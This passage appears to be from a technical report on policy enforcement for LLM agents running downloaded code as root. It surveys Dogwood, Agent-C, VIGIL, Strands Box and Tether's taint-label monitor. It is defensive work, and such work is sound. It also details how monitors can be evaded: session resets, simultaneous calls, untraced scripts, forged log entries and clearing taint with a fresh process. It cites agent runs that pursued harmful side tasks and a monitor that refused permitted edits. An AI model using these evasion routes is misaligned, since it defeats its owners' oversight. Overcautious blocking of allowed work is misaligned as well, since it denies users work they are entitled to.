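The rule by cases has this form. In the refused sequence, the violation would occur when k starts as root on the laptop. The history and the pending request together contain everything needed to recognise the violation, so the harness can refuse the request before any harm is done.

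The harness can keep one line per hash instead of searching the whole history for each request for root. The line records whether the code has been downloaded, verified and rehearsed, and the time of any unused approval. The harness updates the line after each event and checks it when root is requested.

Rules about what an agent must do later are harder to enforce. If a rule requires the agent to delete the virtual machine eventually, no step ever violates it, because the agent could still delete it later. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) puts such obligations on a "mustlist", separate from a blocklist of forbidden actions. Its example is a calendar agent that must email every attendee immediately after it changes an event. A monitor that can only refuse tool calls could block all others until the agent sends the emails, but it couldn't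 send them itself.

A harness that can take actions itself, as well as block the agent's, can enforce more rules. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, studies enforcers that can both cause and suppress actions. The rules an enforcer can enforce depend on those powers. For example, the owner can have the harness delete the virtual machine at a fixed time instead of relying on the agent to do it.

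### Dogwood

Amazon released a language for rules of this kind, Dogwood, as open source in August 2026. Dogwood extends Cedar, and every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. The addition is a clause, `when temporal`, for conditions on earlier tool calls and their results. Modelled on an example in AWS's *Temporal policies*, the verification condition could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
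  action == AgentCore::Action::"RunFile",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"VerifyFile"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.sha256: context.input.sha256,
    output.matches: true
  }
};
```

`formerly within 1h` is ◇⁻ with a time limit. The rule permits the run only if, in the past hour, a call to a `VerifyFile` tool with the same hash returned a match. The last line of the condition is needed because a check that reports a mismatch also counts as a response. Other operators count events, add up values or test whether something has remained true since a given event. Before each decision, Dogwood evaluates the temporal condition against the history and passes the result to Cedar as one more field, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*.

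In Amazon's hosted service, the history covers one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session therefore resets any rate limit. The effect on the install rule is worse, because the formula applies only to files the agent downloaded earlier, and a new session's history contains no downloads. An agent could save a script in one session and run it as root in the next without meeting any of the conditions. The time window, which can't exceed 24 hours, has the same effect on older downloads. The form above is safer because it requires verification for every root run, whether or not the history includes a download, so losing the history leads to a refusal.

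Simultaneous calls can get past a rule that counts only completed calls. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of a policy that caps total transfers at 5,000 dollars by adding up completed ones. If three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive together, the policy allows them all because none has completed. If it adds up requests instead, it denies the third. Similarly, if the rule for a single-use approval looks for a completed run of h, two simultaneous requests can both use the approval, so the rule has to count requests. Dogwood includes the current request in the count, so the limit must be one rather than zero.

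Rules that depend on earlier tool calls are also harder to analyse. Cedar's analysis tools don't work on temporal conditions, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language. An owner can still test such a rule on a simplified model. Doshi and colleagues described their calendar agent in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser soon found sequences that leaked private data when there were no rules, but it found none once the rules were added, and harmless sequences still worked. An owner could search in the same way for a sequence that gives unverified code root on the host, but the result would hold only for the model and for sequences up to the set length.

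AWS intends the open-source interpreter for trying out the language, not for production. Anyone who deploys Dogwood independently also needs an event log with authenticated events, reliable timestamps and durable storage. If the agent could write to that log, it could record a verification that never happened.

Amazon has since made such policies easier to write. AWS Greenlight, available in preview, uses a language model to draft rules from an organisation's documents and records of tool calls, as Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports. Before a team accepts a change, Greenlight lists the recorded calls that the new rule would have blocked. A team writing an install policy could use this list to quickly find legitimate installations that the policy would stop.

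### Agent-C

Agent-C, a research system from December 2025, checks the order of calls while the model is still generating them. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give it a small language with predicates such as `Before`, `After` and `Seq`. The verification condition would be:

```
Before(run_root(hash = h1), True,
       verify(hash = h2), h1 == h2)
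```

A call to `verify` with hash h1 must come before any call to `run_root` with the same hash. `True` means the rule applies to every value of h1. A complete rule would also test the result of the verification, and `Before` allows this. Rules can also depend on the current state of a tool, such as whether a virtual machine is running.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and turns the history and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then determines whether the session could still continue without breaking a rule. If the session can't, Agent-C discards the call. With open-weight models, Agent-C returns to the start of the call and has the model generate a different one. With models it can reach only through a company's API, it has to prompt the model again. After a set number of failures, it puts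 an error message in the history in place of the call.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with a second model playing the customer. It has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, and each business has a written policy. One rule, for example, requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before looking up an order. The researchers added 17 cases for each business in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy.

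| Model | Conformance without Agent-C, % | With Agent-C, % | Utility without Agent-C, % | With Agent-C, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4 | 100 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 100 | 66.1 | 70.6 |

Conformance is how well the agent kept to the policy, and utility is the share of tasks it completed while doing so. On average, open-weight models conformed 37.8 per cent of the time without any safeguard, 73.8 per cent with DynaGuard (a model that judges each call), 82.3 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C. In the hostile shop cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm more than 20 per cent of the time without safeguards, while no model caused harm with Agent-C.

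Agent-C achieves perfect conformance because it discards any call that breaks a rule. The utility figures show that strict rules on order need not stop an agent from finishing its work. Part of the gain in utility arises because a task completed in breach of the policy counts as a failure. But an agent that Agent-C only blocked would also have failed, so the models must often have found a permitted way to continue. On the shop tasks, the utility of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B rose from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent.

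The experiment is weaker evidence about installing software, because every action in τ-bench is a named tool with typed arguments, and none is a shell command. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes a tool's state between the check and the call. That assumption often fails on a laptop, where downloaded code may be running in the background, so the helper still has to copy the file and hash the copy.

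### Actions missing from the event history

Dogwood and Agent-C can apply their rules only to events that the harness records. If the agent calls a tool named `Download`, the harness can record download(h). But if the agent runs `python3 setup.py`, the harness records only that shell command, even if the program downloads ten files and starts one of them with `sudo`. The history then contains no download and no root run, so the formula is satisfied because its left side never becomes true.

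VIGIL, Li and colleagues' monitor, partly closes this gap by translating raw tool calls into events. It can detect, for instance, that a command wrote a particular file and that a later command used it. On 152 labelled runs of agents using skills, it found 95.8 per cent of the policy violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. Its combined score on these two measures was 15.8 points higher than that of the best rival system. Unlike Agent-C, it misses some violations, probably because it has to interpret untidy logs and rules written in ordinary language. Li and colleagues also state that VIGIL cannot observe anything a script does internally, without a tool call.

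The owner can do more by removing the other ways to get root. If `sudo` allows only the helper program, and the agent's account has no Docker access or administrator role, every root run the agent starts has to go through the helper, which records it. A script may still download files without creating a log event, but it can't run them as root unnoticed. The owner then only has to change the rule to treat any file without a known origin as downloaded.

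Strands Box, a sandbox that AWS released in October 2026, records more of what happens inside a command. It replaces the shell and Python with AWS's own interpreters, which submit actions to a Dogwood engine before carrying them out. A broker for MCP servers and a network gateway do the same. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), all four write to one history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. With these records, a rule could also recognise when one command downloads a file and the next executes it, which Monperrus's hook can't do.

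Strands Box's engine and history don't cover reads and writes in folders that the owner lets the agent access directly, so downloaded installers should go somewhere else. The interpreters presumably can't follow the internal steps of a compiled installer, which is neither shell nor Python, though its network traffic still has to pass the gateway. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the interpreters add complex code that the owner has to trust, and that a bug in them could let an agent bypass the policy. Strands Box is also still a developer preview for Macs with Apple processors.

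Rex checks every operation of the scripts it runs, but it can't run the vendor's installer. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) reports that, where possible, Rex refers to an open file by its descriptor, a number the kernel assigns, instead of its path. Replacing the path with a link after the check then doesn't change which file Rex uses.

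The formula identifies code by its hash, so it can miss downloaded code even when the history is complete. If the agent downloads an archive and unpacks it, the programs inside have different hashes from the archive, and the history records no download of them. Treating unknown files as downloaded keeps these programs from running as root, but it also blocks programs the agent built from the owner's source code. To tell the two apart, the harness needs to mark the archive as downloaded and copy that mark to every file unpacked from it.

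## Rules over trust labels that follow the code

The harness copies a downloaded archive's integrity label to its contents. This label records how much the owner trusts the origin of some data or code. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted and untrusted. If the vendor's archive is untrusted, every program the agent unpacks from it is also untrusted, but a program the agent builds entirely from the owner's source code is trusted.

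### Biba's model

Kenneth Biba set out rules for trust labels in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. He was concerned with who could change information that others relied on, whereas military computer security had until then dealt mainly with who could read secret information. His concern included indirect changes, such as when a trusted program uses a malicious subroutine.

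Biba's low-water mark policy gives every process and file a level, with higher levels for more trusted ones:

```
process s reads file o:     level(s) becomes min( level(s), level(o) )
process s changes file o:   allowed only if level(o) ≤ level(s)
```

A process drops to the lowest trust level of anything it has read, and it can't change anything above that level. Biba counts executing a file as reading it, since a process gets its instructions by reading them. A trusted shell that runs an untrusted script therefore becomes untrusted and can no longer change trusted system files.

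The rules for reading and writing also cover copying, because a program copies a file by reading it and writing another. Reading lowers the program to at most the original file's trust level, and the program can then write only to files at or below that level. The same holds for each later copy, so Biba could prove that information never reaches a file more trusted than the one it came from, however many times it is copied.

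Under this policy, the level of a process can only fall. As MITRE points out, a process can cut itself off from files it needs to change, and the only remedy is to restart it.

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) brought the policy to ordinary Linux machines, using two levels. System programs and their settings are high, while users' files and downloads are low. LOMAC also treats every network interface as a low-level file (section "Monitoring Processes"), so a process drops to the low level the first time it reads from the network, and any process it starts later begins at that level.

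LOMAC does not exempt root. If a developer ran `sudo bash install.sh`, the script would have root's user ID, but its low integrity level would stop it from writing to `/usr/local/bin`, which has a high one. The installation would fail whether or not the script was malicious.

### Endorsement

A downloaded program can become part of a trusted system only if its trust label can be raised. Raising a label takes a deliberate step called endorsement, and it matters who may perform it. If an agent could endorse files, an attacker could get a malicious script trusted by convincing the agent that it was safe.

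*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests relaxing a label on the grounds of either a person's authorisation or authenticated provenance, such as a code change from a maintainer with a verified identity. A policy must authorise the label change, and enforcement continues afterwards. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, a model's explanation can point to evidence but can't itself clear a label. SafeFlow also blocks privileged execution that the task doesn't need or that isn't authorised for its target.

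### Labels for a language model

Taint is the label that an agent takes on from what it has read. You can fairly easily trace which input affected which output in a program that copies files, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that the model's output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. One untrusted web page in the agent's context therefore taints every command the agent writes afterwards.

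*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies the low-water mark to agents. When a model reads untrusted data, its privilege falls to that of the data's source. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a check that also covers what the agent passes to a tool. The policy sets a maximum label for the call and for each argument, and the call goes ahead only if every label is within its limit. The argument check matters for downloads because an agent that has read nothing untrusted can still pass an untrusted file to a root shell.

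### How Tether follows a command

Tether applies labels to agents that run arbitrary shell commands. Its designers work at Google DeepMind, Google, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Like PORTICO, it is a reference monitor. For each command, *Tether* describes these steps:

1. Tether runs the command on a disposable layer over the real files, as `try` does, and records its system calls. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests.
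2. A component called Isolate translates the system calls into abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including `read`, `copy`, `downloadNet` and `escalatePrivilege`.
3. A policy monitor checks each action and updates the labels for those it allows.
4. If the policy allows every action, Tether commits the file changes. Otherwise it discards them.

The proxy forwards a held request once the policy has allowed everything up to that point. If the policy refuses a later action, Tether can discard the file changes but can't recall a request it has already sent.

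Abstract actions make the policy independent of how the agent words a command. `cp a.txt b.txt`, `cat a.txt > b.txt` and a Python script that does the same thing all produce the same action, a copy from `a.txt` to `b.txt`. System calls don't show which bytes ended up where, so if a process reads `a.txt` and later writes `b.txt`, Isolate treats `b.txt` as a copy of `a.txt`, even if their contents are unrelated.

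Since each copy inherits the label of its source, one rule covers a chain of copies of any length. Matching these chains in a history of events, such as Dogwood's, requires a separate pattern for each sequence of copying actions. With *m* actions that can copy a file and chains of up to *k* steps, that makes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns, or 120 for three actions and up to four steps.

### Tether's state

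Tether keeps track of three things, written ⟨T, P, σ⟩:

| Part | Meaning | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| T | The agent's taint, from everything in its working memory | (Public, Trusted) |
| P | The agent's privilege, either User or Admin | User |
| σ | The label of each file, network source and other resource | Set by the owner, or (Public, Trusted) by default |

A label in the test policy has two parts, one for confidentiality and one for integrity:

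```
Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret
Trusted < Untrusted
```

Here a higher label means more restrictions, so the order is the reverse of Biba's. A ⊑ B means that label A is no higher than label B in either part. A ⊔ B combines the two labels by taking the higher value in each part, so (Public, Untrusted) ⊔ (Secret, Trusted) is (Secret, Untrusted).

These are the actions that matter most for an installation, leaving aside the label of the destination folder, which Tether also takes into account:

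| Action | What changes |
|---|---|
| The agent reads file f | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) |
| The agent receives text from network source s | T becomes T ⊔ σ(s) |
| The agent writes to file f | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T |
| A command copies file a to file b | σ(b) becomes σ(a) |
| A command saves a download from s as file f | σ(f) becomes σ(s) |
| A command gains privilege p | P becomes p |

### The privilege rule and its proof

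The test policy has 24 rules, and only one of them concerns gaining privilege:

```
escalatePrivilege:   allow if T ⊑ (Internal, Trusted), otherwise deny
```

The agent can therefore become root only while it has read nothing that is Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted.

Tether's designers proved that the whole policy has a property they call "No tainted escalation". Let T₀ and P₀ be the agent's taint and privilege at any point in a session, and P′ its privilege after any number of further actions that the policy allows:

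```
if T₀ ⋢ (Internal, Trusted), then P′ = P₀
and the policy denies every attempt to escalate
```

The taint T changes only through ⊔, which never lowers it, so an agent whose taint exceeds the limit stays above it. The rule then denies every escalation, and no other action changes P. No other rule can override the denial, because the full policy allows an action only if this rule does.

The designers used a language model to help find the proofs and checked them with Lean, a program that mechanically verifies each step. Lean would therefore have rejected any proof in which the model had made a mistake.

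But the proof is about abstract actions, and its value for a real machine depends on several assumptions. Isolate has to report every action relevant to the policy, and the owner has to set the initial labels correctly. The kernel, the tracing program, the disposable file layer, the proxy and Lean's own software all have to work. The threat model excludes kernel exploits and sandbox escapes. This matters for downloaded code because Tether runs a command on the host's kernel before it has finished checking the command, so a kernel exploit could do its damage before Tether refused to allow it.

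The designers tested the assumption about Isolate separately. They generated chains of file operations with known correct labels, carried out each step through a randomly chosen Linux mechanism, and compared the results with those labels. They fixed the bugs they found through this testing and through a later exercise in which an agent tried to get past the monitor.

### The install script under Tether's rule

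Tether does not discuss how this rule would treat a vendor's install script. What follows is an inference from the published policy.

Suppose the developer gives the agent the script's address, so the agent has no need to read the vendor's page:

1. The agent runs `curl -fsSLo install.sh vendor.example/install.sh`. The response goes straight into a file, so `install.sh` takes the label of `vendor.example` and the agent's taint stays the same.
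2. The owner has set no label for `vendor.example`, so it has the default label (Public, Trusted). The script is therefore trusted as well.
3. The agent runs `sudo bash install.sh`. Its taint is still (Public, Trusted), so the rule allows the escalation.

Labelling the vendor's site as untrusted would change the second step but not the third. The script would then be untrusted, but the privilege rule checks only the agent's taint, not the script's label. If the script prints anything, Isolate raises the agent's taint because the output may have reached the agent, but by then the script already has root.

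The vendor's original one-line command pipes the script without saving it to a file. Isolate may then report that the agent itself received the text. The default labels mark that text as trusted too, so the rule still allows the escalation.

If the agent uses `curl` to read the vendor's page, the text enters its working memory and the taint becomes untrusted. The rule then denies every escalation for the rest of the session, including harmless ones such as restarting a service. This guards against an agent that hostile text may have misled, but not against a hostile file that the agent downloads without reading.

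Some of Tether's other rules would still apply to the script while it ran as root:

- Protected paths: the policy lists system files that no command may change, including `/etc/passwd` and everything in `/usr/bin`, unless the owner has made an exception for the task.
- Secrets: if the owner has labelled a private SSH key Secret, the policy blocks an attempt to send it to an outside server.
- Hosts: the owner can limit a task to certain network hosts, although the default list permits all of them.

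A single denial discards all the file changes that the command made. A script that installed the database tool and also edited `/etc/passwd` would leave neither change behind. But if `/usr/local/bin` is not on the protected list, a script could install a malicious program there as easily as the genuine one. If the directory is on the list, Tether blocks both.

### A stronger rule

Tether's policy already contains a better check in another place. When the owner has made an exception for a protected path, a command can copy a file there only if the agent's taint and the file's own label are both at most (Internal, Trusted). A rule for root needs the same two checks, along with a way to endorse a file after verification:

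```
network source s:    σ(s) = (Public, Untrusted)

escalatePrivilege:   allow if T ⊑ (Internal, Trusted)
                     or a person has approved this exact run

rootInput(f):        allow if σ(f) is Trusted

endorse(f):          allow only for the root-owned helper program,
                     after the hash of f has matched;
                     σ(f) then becomes Trusted
```

The policy denies these actions in all other cases.

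Isolate would report a new action, `rootInput`, whenever a process running as root reads a file, a pipe or a network connection. Checking only the program that `sudo` starts would miss the script in `sudo bash install.sh`, because `sudo` starts `bash`, which the owner trusts, and `bash` then reads the script. `sudo python3 setup.py` has the same problem. Biba avoided it by treating execution as a kind of reading, and Fraser by lowering the integrity level of a process that reads a low-integrity file "as data or as program text".

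The new rule also covers scripts that the agent writes itself. If the agent has read a hostile web page and then writes a script, the script takes on the agent's taint, so a root shell can't read it. A script that tries to download something while running as root fails because the connection is untrusted. The harness therefore has to fetch and verify everything the installer needs beforehand.

Two kinds of program need exceptions. The helper has to read an untrusted script to compute its hash. `apt` has to read packages from the network, and since it checks them against a signed index, the owner can let it endorse packages from permitted archives. Both programs become part of what the owner has to trust, so the list of exceptions should stay very short.

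Under the stronger rule, the agent would become tainted when it reads the vendor's installation page, and the script it saves would be untrusted. The helper copies the script into its own directory, finds that the hash matches the owner's stored value, and endorses the copy. The developer approves one run, so the policy allows the escalation despite the agent's taint, and the root shell can read the endorsed copy. If the hash doesn't match, the script stays untrusted, and the developer's approval makes no difference.

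The table compares what the rules would decide for this script, leaving aside protected paths and the other restrictions:

| Situation | Tether's rule, default labels | Tether's rule, network untrusted | Stronger rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified script; the agent has read nothing from the web | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Unverified script; the agent has read the vendor's page | Allow | Deny | Deny |
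| Endorsed script and approved run; the agent has read the vendor's page | Allow | Deny | Allow |

Tether's rule gives the wrong answer in the first and last rows when network sources are labelled untrusted. It lets a clean agent run an unverified script as root, but it stops a tainted agent from running a verified script that the developer has approved.

The exception for approved runs means that "No tainted escalation" no longer holds. The owner would have to prove a different property, for instance that no root process apart from the helper and `apt` ever reads untrusted input. This should be easy for the abstract actions, since the `rootInput` rule is almost identical to it. It is harder to make sure that Isolate reports every such read.

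A policy that endorsed files based on their build records would have endorsed the malicious TanStack and keyv releases, so installing on the host still requires a trial run, a minimum age and the other conditions.

There is also little evidence yet about how endorsement works in practice. Tether's designers left it out because their test policy didn't need it, though they say it would be easy to add. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks labels inside the Linux kernel. A model translated 607 rules from real projects into ActPlane's language, and none of them used endorsement.

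### Tests on recorded coding-agent runs

Tether's designers tested the published policy, not the stronger rule above, on recordings of coding agents. The recordings came from two collections of software and system administration tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. The designers rebuilt each environment, replayed the agent's commands one at a time, and noted whether Tether blocked any of them.

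They used the same rules for every task but adjusted the labels and the lists of permitted files and hosts to fit each task's description. For comparison, they ran an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode on the same recordings, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added as text.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
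| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

With its default rules, auto mode blocked 35.3 per cent of the harmless runs in MonitoringBenchHonest, mainly because it refused file edits that the task description explicitly allowed. Its results were much closer to Tether's on LinuxArena, where it caught 97.9 per cent of attacks and blocked 5.7 per cent of harmless runs. Tether caught 100 per cent of attacks and blocked 5.0 per cent of harmless runs.

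Auto mode failed to detect attacks inside scripts, but Tether can observe a script's effects no matter what the command looks like. This is the most relevant difference for downloaded installers.

The perfect score is for a selected set of 344 attacks in which Tether could trace every action. The designers excluded runs that they couldn't replay to the end, that depended on services they couldn't imitate, or that included background processes, database queries or other actions Tether doesn't model. They also excluded attacks that break no data-flow rule and can be recognised only by reading the content. They estimate that 28.2 per cent of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent in LinuxArena need a model to inspect the content.

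The designers also refined the policy by running drafts on recordings from the benchmarks, so its rules may fit these tasks better than new ones. Even if the 344 attacks were a random sample, blocking all of them would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 0.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Google's researchers had an interest in the outcome because Google competes with Anthropic, which makes auto mode. Anthropic had a similar interest when it paid for the comparison with Codex. The open-source version may also behave differently from the product. But the designers made a reasonable effort to be fair by giving auto mode their own policy, which reduced its false positives below Tether's.

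Tether's false positives matter more for installations than the average suggests. Of the 74 harmless runs it blocked, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files such as `/etc/passwd`, some of them during package installation. Another 17 involved reading secret files, and seven involved hosts that the task hadn't declared. The designers consider the blocks on protected files and undeclared hosts correct, but suggest that Tether could ask the user instead of blocking the run.

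Because attacks are rare, most blocked runs can be harmless even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack, and Tether blocks it along with 4.7 per cent of the others. Tether would then block 48 runs, 47 of them harmless. If a person had to review all 48, they would soon get used to approving them.

Tests of ActPlane support the idea of following effects below the level of tool calls. Zheng and colleagues replayed 190 short recordings, some of which broke a project's rules directly and some through a script or another file. ActPlane produced the correct outcome in 75.8 per cent of cases, compared with at most 48.9 per cent for three defences that checked tool calls or commands. The gap came mainly from violations inside scripts. ActPlane still missed some violations, mostly because the model that translated the rules had written them too narrowly.

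### Permitted files, background processes and over-tainting

A label records where a file came from, not what it does, so Tether, like Rex, cannot block a malicious program that has a trusted label and is on a permitted path. Neither can stop an agent from putting harmful code in a project file it is supposed to edit. Tether's designers suggest adding a model to inspect the content, but that check would be only as reliable as the model.

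Background processes are a particular problem for installers, because database software often starts a service that keeps running. When the main command ends, Tether stops tracing, pauses any remaining processes, and resumes or ends them according to the policy. It does not observe what resumed processes do. The designers also describe a stricter policy that forbids background processes altogether, but an installer that starts a service could not finish under it.

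Network traffic is also only partly visible, because the proxy in the current version can decrypt connections only to the imitation services in the tests. For a real vendor's site, Tether would be able to identify the host the agent contacted but not read the encrypted request. Tracing system calls with the current tool also slowed the experiments noticeably.

The opposite problem is over-tainting, where labels spread so far that the agent can hardly do anything. A command that searches every file on the machine reads the secret ones too, so Tether has to treat the agent as having seen their contents. The stronger rule would make this worse, because an agent that has read any web page would be tainted from then on. The false positive rate of 4.7 per cent came from tests in which unlabelled sources counted as trusted, so it would probably be higher if every network source were untrusted.

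For ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues recommend starting a fresh process as one way to clear unwanted taint. An owner should be careful with this where root is involved, because if the agent could start the new process itself and pass on what it had read, it could clear its taint just before requesting root.

It is safer to keep untrusted text away from the agent that requests the privilege. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes the Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans the work and another reads untrusted material. For the database tool, the second model could read the vendor's page and return only a version number and an address. Both would still be untrusted because they come from the page, but the harness could check the address against the vendor's domain and the version against the owner's list before the planning agent used either.
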